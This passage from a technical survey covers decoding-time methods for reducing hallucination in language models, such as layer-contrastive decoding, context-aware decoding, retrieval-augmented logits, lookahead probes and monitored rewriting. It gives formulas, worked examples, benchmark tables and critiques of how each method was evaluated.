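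Which layer is used for the comparison seems to matter. Picking one at random gave worse results than ordinary decoding. Using a fixed layer was unreliable, since the best one was layer 10 on one sample of math problems and layer 2 on another. Choosing from the upper layers worked better for short factual answers, while choosing from the lower layers worked better for reasoning and longer text. DoLa increased the time per token by only 1% to 8%. It did not improve factuality in a small GPT-2 model, which Chuang and colleagues attribute to small models not storing distinct knowledge in different layers.

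Other researchers have questioned whether the final layer is the best reference. In *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, Das, Jin and colleagues (2024) extrapolate the important tokens' probabilities beyond the final layer, as if the model had more layers. They also use entropy to choose the lower layer, so the choice doesn't depend on the final layer.

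SLED (Self Logits Evolution Decoding), a 2024 method, slightly adjusts the final layer's logits. According to *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025), it compares these logits with those of earlier layers to estimate what the model knows but does not fully express, then shifts the final logits towards that estimate with an approximate gradient step. The main settings are the size of the step and the number of top tokens it affects. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) reports that SLED was hard to adapt to newer models, which required upgrading the code, consulting SLED's developers and searching for new settings. In one of the paper's examples, a model reasons about whether the comedian Josh Blue could take part in the Paralympics. It correctly states that the Games are for athletes with disabilities but misses that Blue has one, and it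 gives the same wrong answer under greedy decoding and SLED.

### Making the second prediction worse on purpose

An earlier layer may be less reliable for reasons unrelated to the error being targeted, so several methods are designed to provoke the kind of error they are meant to remove.

*LayerCake* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's normal prediction with predictions made while attention to certain tokens is blocked in certain layers. In Llama 2 7B, the early layers attend mostly to punctuation and the marker that opens the text, and the layers from about 5 to 16 attend more to words that carry meaning. When the researchers blocked attention to punctuation in the early layers and to meaningful words in the middle ones, the model's answer to a question about the most popular sport in Japan changed from "Baseball" to "Sumo". LayerCake makes one prediction with each kind of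 attention blocked, contrasts each with the normal prediction, and averages the resulting scores, so it needs three predictions for every token.

LayerCake raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 67% to 75% on FACTOR, which tests whether a model prefers a true continuation of a passage to false ones. It also reportedly raised Llama 2 7B from 41% to 51% on TriviaQA, but the paper's scoring on the question-answering datasets needs checking. Its exact-match scores on Natural Questions are higher than its word-overlap scores, which should not happen because an exact match has complete overlap.

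Induce-then-contrast decoding (ICD), introduced in 2023, fine-tunes a copy of the model to state falsehoods and uses this copy as the weaker prediction. The main model's weights stay the same, but someone has to train the copy and run it alongside. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Factuality in Large Language Models via Decoding-Time Hallucinatory and Truthful Comparators*, add a second copy trained on true answers. With $p$ for the main model's distribution, the new one is

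$$p_{\text{new}}(x) \propto p(x)\,\frac{p_{\text{truthful}}(x)^\beta}{p_{\text{hallucinating}}(x)^\gamma}$$

The exponents $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the influence of the two copies. The usual plausibility rule applies, because even a model trained to hallucinate gets most of its grammar right. Training used about 40,000 instructions with true and false responses.

The 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model scored 37.6% on TruthfulQA's MC1 with ordinary decoding, 46.3% with ICD and 50.7% with the two copies. These scores come from ranking answers that the test supplies, so they don't measure how often the model would write a false answer itself. In a separate test, the model had to judge whether a response in a dialogue was a hallucination. The two copies raised its accuracy from 45% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

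Negative-Direction Aware Decoding (*NDAD*; Qiu, Fan and colleagues, ICLR 2026) avoids the extra training. It gets the second prediction by masking the most important attention heads, the parallel components that make up each attention layer, which makes the model more likely to hallucinate. Because a badly damaged model might make errors that the intact one never would, the method uses two weights rather than simply subtracting the second prediction. One measures how well the damaged signal matches the layer's normal activity, and the other estimates whether tokens that are improbable in the damaged prediction are likely to develop into the final output. A small gradient step, similar to SLED's, then lowers the scores of the tokens that the method associates with hallucination.

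### Taking the document away

When the user supplies a document, there is a more direct source of contrast. The system can run the same model with and without the document and favor the tokens that the document makes more likely. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, call this context-aware decoding (CAD). With $z_{\text{with}}$ and $z_{\text{without}}$ for a token's logits in the two runs, its new score is

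$$s(x) = (1+a)\,z_{\text{with}}(x) - a\,z_{\text{without}}(x)$$

Setting $a = 0$ gives ordinary decoding. Shi and colleagues used $a = 0.5$ for summaries and $a = 1$ for documents that contradict what the model learned in training.

In the paper's example, the prompt states that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but LLaMA still outputs two wins, which was correct before 2022. Suppose $a = 0.5$ and the logits are as follows.

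| Next token | With document | Without document | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.75 |
| Two | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.5 × 2.2 − 0.5 × 2.5 = 2.05 |

"Two" is still slightly ahead after the model reads the document, but the document has raised the logit of "Three" by 1.5 and lowered that of "Two" by 0.3. The new scores put "Three" first and, if these are the only candidates, raise its probability from 45% to 67%. Any $a$ above 0.11 would reverse the order.

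Shi and colleagues tested CAD on eight models with 3 to 30 billion weights, all now outdated. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, CAD raised LLaMA 30B's automatic score for factual consistency from 76.8 to 87.8. They also used NQ-Swap, a set of questions with documents in which the dataset's creators replaced the right answer with a random name of the same kind. The model should answer with the name in the document. LLaMA 30B did so 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with CAD.

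### When the comparison misleads

A contrast helps only if the weaker prediction favours the wrong token over the right one more strongly than the better prediction does. If the amateur in the first example had given Chicago 50% and Honolulu 30%, the ratios would be 1.29 and 0.79, and Chicago would stay first. If the two predictions were identical, every ratio would be 1, and contrastive decoding and DoLa would give the same score to every token that passes the plausibility rule. CAD avoids this problem because its formula returns the original logits when the two predictions are identical.

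These methods can't recover a fact the model lacks, such as Kalai's birthday. The smaller model or earlier layer doesn't have it either, so the differences between the two predictions are noise. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that DoLa also can't correct false information a model picked up in training.

Another weakness of CAD is that it favors the document even when the document is wrong. The answers marked correct in NQ-Swap are false in the real world, so a higher score means the model repeats more of the document's errors. Users want the model to follow the document when they ask for a summary or an answer about company policy, but doing so is harmful if a search has returned an unreliable page.

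CAD can also make the output worse when the document and the model's memory agree. Suppose a document states that Obama was born in Honolulu and later worked in Chicago. The birthplace was already in the model's memory, so the document doesn't change the logit for "Honolulu", but it makes "Chicago" more likely by mentioning it.

| Next token | With document | Without document | Score at $a$ = 0.5 | Score at $a$ = 1 |
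|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honolulu | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Chicago | 1.0 | −1.5 | 2.25 | 3.5 |

With only these two candidates, ordinary decoding gives Honolulu a probability of 88%, but CAD chooses Chicago at $a = 1$. The plausibility rule would not prevent this, because Chicago has more than a tenth of Honolulu's probability. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, CAD lowered the accuracy of the largest FLAN-T5 model from 85.5% to 82.5% on the original questions, with their documents unaltered. This model had trained on those questions, so there was often nothing to correct.

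### Contrasting only where there is a conflict

Adaptive versions of CAD vary the strength of the contrast from token to token. AdaCAD, from 2024, replaces the fixed $a$ with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions with and without the document. In the Honolulu example, the divergence is only 0.04, so the right answer stays well ahead, with a score of 3.0 against 1.1. In the World Cup example, it is 0.10, just short of the 0.11 needed to put "Three" first, so a rule that keeps the contrast weak enough to preserve correct answers can also leave it too weak to fix a wrong one. Another adaptive version uses entropy to detect conflicts.

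Researchers are still working on this problem. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) aim to prevent what they call "neutral regression". *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) splits the contrast into factors.

CAD also makes answers stiffer, since it favors words from the document over the model's usual phrasing. Collaborative Decoding (CoDe), from *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (Yang, Si and Lin, 2025), tries to keep the text natural by adding the two predictions together:

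$$s(x) = a\,z_{\text{with}}(x) + (1-a)\,z_{\text{without}}(x)$$

Here $a$ is between 0 and 1, so the prediction without the document has a positive weight, whereas in CAD its weight is negative. CoDe sets $a$ at each token from the confidence of the two predictions and the divergence between them:

$$a = \frac{\delta\,C_{\text{with}}}{C_{\text{without}} + \delta\,C_{\text{with}}}, \qquad C = \sqrt{\frac{p_{\max}}{H+\eta}}, \qquad \delta = \gamma\, e^{JS}$$

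Here $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the top token, $H$ is the entropy, and $\eta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The best value of $\gamma$ was about 3. With $\gamma = 3$ and two equally confident predictions, $a$ is 0.75 when the predictions agree and at most 0.89 when they share no tokens.

Blending alone would make the World Cup error worse, because it restores some of the probability the model originally gave to the outdated answer "Two". CoDe therefore re-ranks the leading candidates. It raises the scores of tokens whose hidden states resemble those of the document's tokens and of tokens that attend strongly to the document. In the paper's example, this changes the number of seasons Michael Jordan played from 14, the model's memorized answer, to 15, the number in the document.

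The table shows results for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model on FaithDial, a set of conversations with supporting documents. A language model judged whether each reply was faithful. The other two columns show scores for varied wording and for using the document without copying it.

| Decoding | Judged faithful | Variety | Use without copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 86.9% | 31.4 | 30.0 |
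| Top-p | 79.7% | 35.6 | 34.3 |
| CAD | 90.4% | 29.2 | 21.7 |
| CoDe | 90.8% | 35.6 | 29.9 |

CoDe was as faithful as CAD and as varied as top-p. Five human raters compared replies on 200 conversations and found CoDe's more natural than those from greedy decoding, by 1.5 to 1.

The gain in faithfulness comes mainly from the re-ranking. Without that step, the model's replies were faithful 85.5% of the time, slightly less often than with greedy decoding. The gain is smaller in newer and larger models. CoDe raised the share of faithful replies from 92.2% to 94% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 91.9% to 92.6% for Qwen2.5-14B.

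### Adding evidence from other text

Instead of subtracting a bad prediction, a system can add evidence from text that it trusts. Graph-Retrieved Adaptive Decoding, from *GRAD* (Nguyen, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), starts with about 100 questions and answers. The model reads them once, and for every pair of adjacent tokens, the software records the logit that the model gave to the second token. If a pair occurs several times, it adds the logits up. The result is a table, or graph, of which tokens tend to follow which. When the model later writes an answer, the software looks up the last token in the graph, scales the recorded values to match the model's own logits, and adds them:

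$$z_{\text{new}}(x) = z_{\text{model}}(x) + a\,z_{\text{graph}}(x)$$

The graph looks back only one token, so it contains very little about particular facts. After "in", it supports the same continuations whatever the question. In the paper's main example, the model wrongly dates the start of a La Niña event to October 2020, but with GRAD it gives July 2020. The graph has no record of that context. It favors a space after "from", and the model then produces the right month.

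On PreciseWikiQA, a set of short factual questions, GRAD lowered Llama 3.2 3B's hallucination rate (the share of attempted answers that were hallucinations) from 79.1% to 70.5%. Correct answers rose from 20.5% to 27.4% of all questions, and refusals rose from 2.1% to 7.1%. Qwen2.5-3B's hallucination rate fell only from 70.3% to 67.3%.

GRAD also improved accuracy by 6 to 10 points on questions that the supplied passage doesn't answer. But the graph's 100 examples for this test were also unanswerable questions, so the graph may just have made the model more likely to reply that the answer is unknown. The method is also sensitive to its one setting, $a$. On WikiQA, a set of open-ended questions, Qwen2.5-3B with greedy decoding scored 57.4 on truthfulness multiplied by informativeness. The score rose to 59.6 with $a$ at 0.1, but fell to 41.9 at 1 and 11.9 at 2.

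Three of the same researchers used more of the preceding text in *Retrieval-Augmented Decoding for Improving Truthfulness in Open-ended Generation* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2025; presented at ECML PKDD 2026). Retrieval-Augmented Decoding (RAD) slides a window of eight tokens along verified answers. At each position, it stores a vector that represents the meaning of those eight tokens and the model's full set of logits for the next one. During generation, it finds stored windows whose similarity to the last eight tokens exceeds 0.7, averages their logits with more weight on the closest matches, and adds a fraction of the result to the model's logits. If no window is similar enough, the logits don't change.

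The table gives the product of truthfulness and informativeness, as judged by a language model.

| Model | TruthfulQA, greedy | TruthfulQA, RAD | WikiQA, greedy | WikiQA, RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.1 | 43.3 | 50.4 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.3 | 54.6 | 68.7 | 69.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.7 | 57.9 | 71.8 | 72.9 |

Gemma 2 9B gained more on TruthfulQA, from 58.3 to 63.3. The improvements are consistent but small, since 2 points on the 417 TruthfulQA test questions is about eight answers. On summaries, RAD raised Mistral's hallucination rate from 18.3% to 19.2%.

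RAD mostly changes tokens where the model is unsure. For Qwen2.5-7B, it changed almost none of the tokens in the lowest-entropy half and 37% of those in the highest-entropy quarter. Ten stored answers worked nearly as well as several hundred. Ten answers can't contain the facts for hundreds of unrelated questions, so RAD probably encourages the cautious wording of truthful answers more than it supplies information. Storing the full sets of logits for 100 TruthfulQA answers takes about 12 gigabytes.

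### Repeat tests on newer models

Papers that introduce new decoding methods usually test older ones for comparison, which provides some independent evidence. The table gives examples for DoLa and CAD. Higher scores are better.

| Repeat test by | Model | Test | Greedy | DoLa | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | FACTOR | 67.0 | 55.5 | – |
| Yang, Si and Lin | Llama 2 7B | NQ-Swap | 26.3 | 21.4 | 31.9 |
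| Yang, Si and Lin | Qwen2.5-14B | FaithDial | 91.9 | – | 91.9 |
| *GRAD* | Llama 3.2 3B | PreciseWikiQA | 20.5 | 19.8 | 19.3 |
| Nguyen, Gupta and Le | Qwen2.5-7B | WikiQA | 68.7 | 68.8 | 65.3 |
| Nguyen, Gupta and Le | Gemma 2 9B | TruthfulQA | 58.3 | 59.1 | 60.3 |

DoLa's large gains on the first LLaMA models did not reappear in later tests. Nguyen, Gupta and Le tested it on open-ended questions with four models, and the combined score changed by less than 2 points for each, sometimes downwards. Wu and colleagues found that DoLa and SLED did worse than greedy decoding on FACTOR for all three models they tested. DoLa had improved results on other parts of FACTOR by up to 4 points in the original experiments.

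The results for CAD are mixed, and some of the tests are unfair to it. The GRAD paper's prompts for WikiQA contained no document. The prompt for CAD differed only in lacking the instruction to answer in one or two sentences, so CAD apparently contrasted the predictions with and without that instruction. On tasks with a document, CAD made Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Qwen2.5 models somewhat more faithful in Yang, Si and Lin's dialogues, but it raised the hallucination rate for all four models in Nguyen, Gupta and Le's summaries, for example from 7% to 10.6% for Qwen2.5-3B.

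These tests all come from teams promoting a competing method, who had little reason to find the best settings for the older methods. DoLa in particular depends on choosing the right range of layers. The tests also used models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how the methods perform on current models.

Some results that look like replications are copied from earlier papers. The papers by Lee, Park and colleagues and by Yang, Xiao and colleagues both report an MC1 of 32.97% for DoLa on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model, below the 37.62% for greedy decoding. Lee, Park and colleagues took the DoLa figure from the 2023 paper on ICD, and the figure in the other paper matches it to the last digit, so the two count as a single test.

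## Forecasting and intervening together

Most of the decoding methods described so far do not estimate whether the answer is likely to be false. Several systems add this estimate and use it to decide when to change what the model writes.

Such a system can raise the share of true statements either by correcting false ones or by leaving them out. Suppose a biography contains 4 true statements and 12 false ones, so 25% are true. Correcting 4 of the false statements raises the share to 50%, and so does deleting 8 of them. The reader gets 8 true statements in the first case and only 4 in the second, so the percentage doesn't show whether the content has improved.

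### Looking ahead before choosing a token

In *HALLUCANA*, Li, Dayanik and colleagues (2024) describe a system that estimates the risk before the model writes anything and checks again along the way. HalluCana works as follows:

1. The model reads the prompt, and a small neural network uses the last token's hidden state to estimate how factual the response will be. If the estimate is below a threshold, the system declines.
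2. Otherwise, the model starts writing with greedy decoding. The system computes the entropy at each token and does nothing more if it is low.
3. If the entropy is high, the system takes the three most probable tokens and lets the model continue each one until it has eight tokens or the sentence ends. This is called lookahead.
4. A second network scores each continuation, using the hidden state of its last token.
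5. The system vetoes candidates with a score below a second threshold and re-ranks the others.
6. If it has vetoed all three, it writes a full stop.

The entropy rule places the checks mostly at points where several continuations are plausible. In the paper's example, "King Charles was born in the Buckingham Palace", "Buckingham" is one of several possible places, but once it is written, "Palace" is almost certain to follow.

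With $\ell(x)$ for the model's own score for a candidate and $c(x)$ for the lookahead score, the re-ranking uses

$$\text{score}(x) = \ell(x)\,c(x)^\alpha$$

The paper calls $\ell(x)$ a logit score, but the formula works only if $\ell(x)$ is positive, so it is presumably a probability. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, the veto threshold is 0.3, and the candidates for Obama's birthplace have the following invented numbers.

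| Candidate | Model's probability | Lookahead score | Combined score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 60% | 0.2 | 0.27 | Vetoed |
| Honolulu | 25% | 0.7 | 0.21 | Chosen |
| Jakarta | 8% | 0.4 | 0.05 | Ranked second |

Without the veto, Chicago would still win, because the model favors it so strongly. Li, Dayanik and colleagues added the veto for such cases.

Earlier lookahead systems compared each continuation with a source document, which works for summaries but not for biographies written from memory. HalluCana replaces the document with two probe networks, which were trained on short trivia answers but are used on long text.

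### Fewer facts, and more of them supported

In the main test, Falcon-7B-instruct, a 2023 model, was prompted to write biographies of 500 people. Software split each biography into single facts and checked them against Wikipedia. The table compares HalluCana with greedy decoding, with beam search (which keeps several partial answers and extends the most probable ones) and with SelfCheckGPT, which samples extra answers and rejects a response that disagrees with them.

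| Method | Questions answered | Facts supported | Supported facts per question asked | Unsupported facts per question asked | Tokens processed per fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 25.4% | 3.9 | 11.3 | 7.8 |
| Beam search | 94.2% | 29.9% | 3.3 | 7.7 | 53.4 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 66.9% | 32.6% | 3.3 | 6.9 | 298.5 |
| HalluCana, forecast only | 71.7% | 30.3% | 3.3 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
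| HalluCana, lookahead only | 75.4% | 30.9% | 3.3 | 7.3 | 51.6 |
| HalluCana, both | 56.3% | 36.0% | 2.9 | 5.2 | 47.1 |

The figures in the two facts-per-question columns are approximate. Each is the product of three averages: the share of questions answered, the number of facts per answer, and the share of facts supported (or unsupported). This method does not account for any link between an answer's length and its accuracy.

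By this estimate, the full system removed more than half of the unsupported facts but also a quarter of the supported ones. Declining 44% of the questions at random would have left about 2.2 supported and 6.4 unsupported facts per question, so HalluCana is clearly better than random refusal. But no version produced more supported facts than greedy decoding, so most of the gain comes from leaving out facts, mainly about people the model describes inaccurately.

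The lookahead contributes to this too. On its own, it reduced the share of questions answered to 75.4%, counting responses of fewer than 16 words as declined. The veto probably ended many of the declined biographies soon after they began.

If each supported fact earns 1 point, HalluCana scores higher than greedy decoding when the penalty for each unsupported fact is more than about 0.15 points. When the penalty is more than about 0.56 points, a system that wrote no biographies would score higher than both.

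Li, Dayanik and colleagues report that quality improved by a factor of up to 2.5. Their quality index is equivalent to

$$\text{GQI} = \frac{0.8\,S - 0.2\,U}{\sqrt{r}}$$

Here $S$ and $U$ are the numbers of supported and unsupported facts per question asked, and $r$ is the share of questions answered. An unsupported fact lowers the index by a quarter of what a supported one adds. Dividing by $\sqrt{r}$ favors systems that answer fewer questions at greater length, because later facts in a biography are harder to guess. Without that division, the improvement is a factor of 1.9. As a check on the table, solving the index for $S$ and $U$ gives 3.7 supported and 11.5 unsupported facts for greedy decoding, and 2.9 and 5.2 for HalluCana.

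The full system processes about six times as many tokens per fact as greedy decoding, but only about three times as many per question because it produces fewer facts. Forecasting adds almost no computation and accounts for much of the reduction in unsupported facts. With a second model, Flan-UL2, the forecast alone did as well as the full system on the quality index (0.61 against 0.59).

Li, Dayanik and colleagues did not measure fluency because they had no automatic measure for it. The three sample biographies they print are mostly fluent, but in two of them the forced full stop cuts off a sentence. One ends with "for over 10 years and has."

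### What the veto and the re-ranking each contribute

The next table shows what happened when Li, Dayanik and colleagues changed one part of HalluCana at a time, on a separate set of 183 people.

| Version | Questions answered | Facts supported | Facts per answer | Tokens processed per fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 48.6% | 33.7% | 14.8 | 48.7 |
| Lookahead at every token | 16.4% | 36.4% | 10.5 | 133.4 |
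| Re-ranking without veto | 66.7% | 25.3% | 19.7 | 50.9 |
| Veto without re-ranking | 49.7% | 32.9% | 14.1 | 48.8 |
| No continuation before scoring | 33.3% | 40.9% | 16.9 | 12.8 |

Checking every token was far too strict because the second network is noisy, and each check adds another chance that it will reject all three candidates by mistake.

Without the veto, only 25.3% of the facts were supported, even though the system still declined a third of the questions and re-ranked the candidates. For an obscure person, all three candidate tokens often lead to false statements. This is another case of the missing-fact problem, where a full stop is better than any name or date.

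Re-ranking seems to help once the veto is in place. It changes the share of supported facts by less than a point, but that figure weights every biography equally, regardless of length. The quality index, which weights every fact equally, implies that re-ranking raised the number of supported facts per question from about 2.0 to 2.5 and lowered the number of unsupported ones from 5.0 to 4.7. The total hardly changed, so some true facts apparently replaced false ones. With only 183 people, the evidence is modest, but it is the best in the paper that the system improves content.

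### A forecast based on familiarity

HalluCana's first network was trained to predict, from the hidden state, how often the names in a question and its answer appear next to one another in the model's training text, rather than whether the answer is right. The researchers counted these names in groups of three. For example, a passage that mentions Barack Obama, "US president" and 2008 in a row is probably about the 2008 election.

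This forecast, from a network trained on frequency, scored 48.1 on a scale where 0 is a random ranking of the biographies and 100 is a perfect one. A network trained on right and wrong answers scored 44.2, and the two networks' predictions had a correlation of 0.63. SelfCheckGPT scored 52.6 with access to the whole response. During generation, the network trained on right and wrong answers did better than the frequency network, scoring 37.5 to its 23.1. HalluCana therefore uses the frequency network for the forecast and the other network for the lookahead.

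These results fit the earlier evidence that forecasts from the prompt largely measure familiarity, which makes associated hallucinations hard to catch. The labels also take a lot of compute to produce, since finding the names in Falcon's training text took about 6,000 GPU hours.

### Changing the hidden state before the first token

Where HalluCana declines, *FACTCHECKMATE*, by Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues (2024), tries to repair the answer in advance. A small classifier combines the hidden states of the question's tokens. If it gives the coming answer a chance of at most 30% of being factual, a second network $g$ computes a correction to the hidden state $h$ of the last token:

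$$\tilde{h} = h + g(h)$$

The system corrects the hidden state once, before the first token, and the model then writes its answer from the corrected state using its usual decoding procedure. The researchers trained the network $g$ on questions the model had answered wrongly, teaching it to turn the hidden state at the end of the wrong answer into the state at the end of the right one. However, the system applies $g$ at the end of a question, where the states may look different.

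Alnuhait and colleagues tested the forecast on 15 versions of open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. It was 70% to 79% accurate on Natural Questions and 66% to 80% accurate on the GSM8K math problems. They compare this with 50% for guessing. But all the models answered the same test questions, and they can't all have got exactly half of them right, so always guessing the more common outcome may do better than 50% for some models.

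To check whether the classifier just recognizes hard questions, they trained another on the word vectors that Llama 2 7B uses before its first layer. It was only 52.3% accurate on medical questions, which rules out the simplest shortcut, recognizing hard questions by their individual words, for one model and one dataset. But separate word vectors contain little information about what a whole question is about, and the small text encoder in Seo and colleagues' experiments predicted errors quite well from the question alone, so the classifier may still be recognizing hard questions.

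Alnuhait and colleagues tested the intervention by having GPT-4o compare answers to Natural Questions with and without the correction. The corrected answers won at least 60% of the comparisons for every model, and their average win rate was 34.4% higher than that of the originals. The researchers describe this as "34.4% more factual" output, but the figure is a difference in win rates, not in the number of right answers. They used a judge because exact matching with the reference answer failed to show the improvement. In their example, the right answer is "May 2024", the original answer is "2025", and the corrected one is "May".

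The system does not tell the model to decline to answer, so the gain probably reflects a change in the content of the answers. But many of the changed answers may still be incomplete or wrong, and a vaguer answer can win a comparison because it contains fewer false claims. The two networks added only 1.2% to the running time.

### Penalizing tokens that depend too much on recall

DESCAPE, a system from September 2026, also uses an internal signal, but uses it to choose tokens. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026) began by studying the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes each token's vector separately and seems to play a large role in recalling facts. They switched off this part in seven neighboring layers at a time and measured how much the probability of a correct trivia answer fell. The drop was largest for layers 12 to 18 in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B,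 and for layers 20 to 26 in Mistral 7B.

For any candidate token $x$, the signal is

$$\delta(x) = \log p(x) - \log p_{\text{off}}(x)$$

where $p_{\text{off}}$ is the probability with those layers' feed-forward parts switched off. The signal is near zero for words such as "the" and higher for names and numbers. Hallucinated tokens had unusually high values more often than other tokens in the same answers. DESCAPE therefore gives a small bonus to moderate values and a penalty to very high ones:

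$$s(x) = \log p(x) - 0.5\max(0,\ \delta(x)-3) + 0.3\cdot\mathbf{1}[0.5 \le \delta(x) < 3]$$

In the paper's example, Llama answers "Finland" when asked which northern European country has had the best school test scores since 2015, but the reference answer is Estonia. If "Finland" has a probability of 50% and a signal of 5, and "Estonia" has a probability of 25% and a signal of 2, then Finland's score is −0.69 − 1.00 = −1.69 and Estonia's is −1.39 + 0.30 = −1.09, so Estonia moves ahead.

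A small probe estimates the signal from one hidden state and the candidate's word vector, because computing it exactly would require a second run of the model at every token. Training the probe requires no truth labels. DESCAPE then uses the probe's scores in a beam search with five partial answers and twelve candidates for each.

The table shows results for TruthfulQA and for biographies, where the score is the share of facts supported.

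| Model | True, greedy | True, DESCAPE | Informative, greedy | Informative, DESCAPE | Biographies, greedy | Biographies, beam search | Biographies, DESCAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9% | 62.0% | 69.9% | 78.2% | 47.1 | 44.9 | 67.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 66.3% | 67.6% | 62.3% | 65.3% | 47.0 | 48.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.0% | 66.4% | 60.9% | 62.8% | 40.7 | 41.4 | 40.8 |

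On TruthfulQA, DESCAPE improved Llama's results by making its answers more informative, though slightly less truthful. The other two models improved a little on both measures. Only Llama made a large gain on biographies, and without the number of facts in each biography, we can't tell how much of that gain comes from omitting doubtful details.

The signal may also explain only part of that gain. In a pilot test on 100 biographies, Llama scored 57.8 with the bonus and penalty both set to zero and 61.6 with them on. In a similar test on TruthfulQA, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 43.6% without them to 52.8% with them. But a second run of the full system scored 48.2%, so chance could account for about half of that increase.

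Replacing the probe's estimates with the exact signal did not improve TruthfulQA results for any of the three models, which suggests that the signal does not mark hallucinations precisely. Correct facts depend on the same layers, and Cheang and colleagues' work on associated hallucinations suggests that some errors arise through the same recall process. The penalty does little damage on short questions. When the model already ranked the right token first, that token stayed first in 98% to almost 100% of cases.

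DESCAPE took 1.10 times as long per token as greedy decoding, but that figure doesn't account for longer answers. On Natural Questions, Llama's answers grew from 12 to 44 tokens on average, which would make each answer take about four times as long to generate. Longer answers also make the scores hard to interpret. The share of Llama's TriviaQA answers that contained the right answer somewhere rose from 41.9% to 49.6%, but the answers were four times as long and so had more chances to include it.

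Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that DESCAPE does not distinguish a missing fact from a known one that the model fails to produce. They designed it for the second case and leave abstention to future work.

### Checking fragments and writing them again

If a model strongly favors a wrong answer, its own signals may not reveal the error. Chang, Cao and Lin (2025), in *Monitoring Decoding*, have a much larger model check the text. The small model writes a fragment of $m$ tokens, and the system compares the probabilities the two models give to each token $y_s$. It accepts the fragment if

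$$\sum_{s=1}^{m} w_s\,\frac{p_{\text{large}}(y_s)}{p_{\text{small}}(y_s)} \ \ge\ \gamma_0 \sum_{s=1}^{m} w_s$$

The weights $w_s$ decrease slightly with each token, so the average ratio must reach $\gamma_0$. If the small model assigns a wrong number 90% probability and the large model assigns it 9%, the ratio is 0.1, which suggests an error. But an average can hide an error, since three tokens with ratios of 2, 1 and 0.1 average about 1 and would pass any threshold below that.

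The system rewrites each rejected fragment with a small tree search. At each step, it tries the two most probable next tokens on each path and keeps the three paths with the best ratios. Contrastive decoding uses the same ratio, but here the small model proposes the text and the large one helps select it.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Small model | Large model | TriviaQA, greedy | TriviaQA, monitored | Natural Questions, greedy | Natural Questions, monitored | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, monitored |
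|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | 64.8% | 72.1% | 36.6% | 40.5% | 24.2% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | 72.4% | 80.8% | 39.6% | 47.4% | 81.4% | 85.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 27B | 54.0% | 64.6% | 23.0% | 31.0% | 60.9% | 79.9% |

These gains reflect better answers, because declining more often would not produce more correct ones. On TruthfulQA, the share of true answers also rose for all three models, by 3.5 to 9.2 percentage points, while the share of informative answers changed little.

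The extra knowledge comes from the large model, however, and Chang, Cao and Lin do not compare their system with the large model answering alone. A developer who can run a 70-billion-weight model might do better to use it directly. On TriviaQA, their system took 5.7 times as long per token as greedy decoding. But the same table lists its speed in tokens per second as 0.37 times the original, which implies a factor of only 2.7, so the actual slowdown is unclear. Methods that write eight full answers and then combine or choose between them took 9 to 16 times as long per token as greedy decoding.

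*Token-Guard*, by Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), also rewrites fragments but has no second model. Most of its test questions come with a passage, so the main aim is faithfulness. For each candidate token, it computes

$$F(x) = 0.6\,\cos(h_x, \bar{h}) + 0.4\,p(x)$$

Here $h_x$ is the candidate's hidden state and $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state of the text accepted so far. The system discards candidates below 0.4. It then scores each fragment on its tokens' scores, how smoothly the hidden states change from token to token, and its similarity to the prompt. It accepts fragments that score at least 0.75 and discards those below 0.55. In fragments that score between these thresholds, it rewrites the weakest token and its neighbors up to three times. Finally, it assembles the fragments into a chain of reasoning, tries again if the chain scores badly, and replies "cannot answer" if that fails too.

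None of these scores measures truth directly. The method can remove tokens that are off topic or improbable, but it will usually keep an error that is relevant and has a high probability. For example, if "Chicago" has a probability of 60% and a similarity of 0.7 to the preceding text, its score is 0.66, well above the threshold. "Honolulu" with the same similarity and a probability of 25% would score 0.52.

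Even so, Token-Guard's reported gains are large. The average F1, which measures word overlap between an answer and the reference, rose from 28.3 to 51.0 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 44.3 to 54.0 for Qwen3-8B. The best competing methods reached 34.7 and 45.8, respectively. Refusals can't explain the increase, since "cannot answer" shares few words with most reference answers. In one case, the model's answer without Token-Guard was that the passage did not give the number of yards a football player had scored. With Token-Guard, it produced the correct answer, 61.

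A better answer format could explain part of the gain. F1 penalizes extra words, and Token-Guard uses prompts written for each dataset, which tell the model, for example, to start with "Yes", "No" or "Maybe" or to give an amount in dollars. On the two datasets Zhu and colleagues used to test the parts separately, removing these prompts lowered the average F1 from 56.2 to 43.9. Removing the token scores instead lowered it to 37.3, so the checks seem to matter as well. Exact match also depends on format, and its average for Llama rose from 0.15 to 0.29 out of 1.

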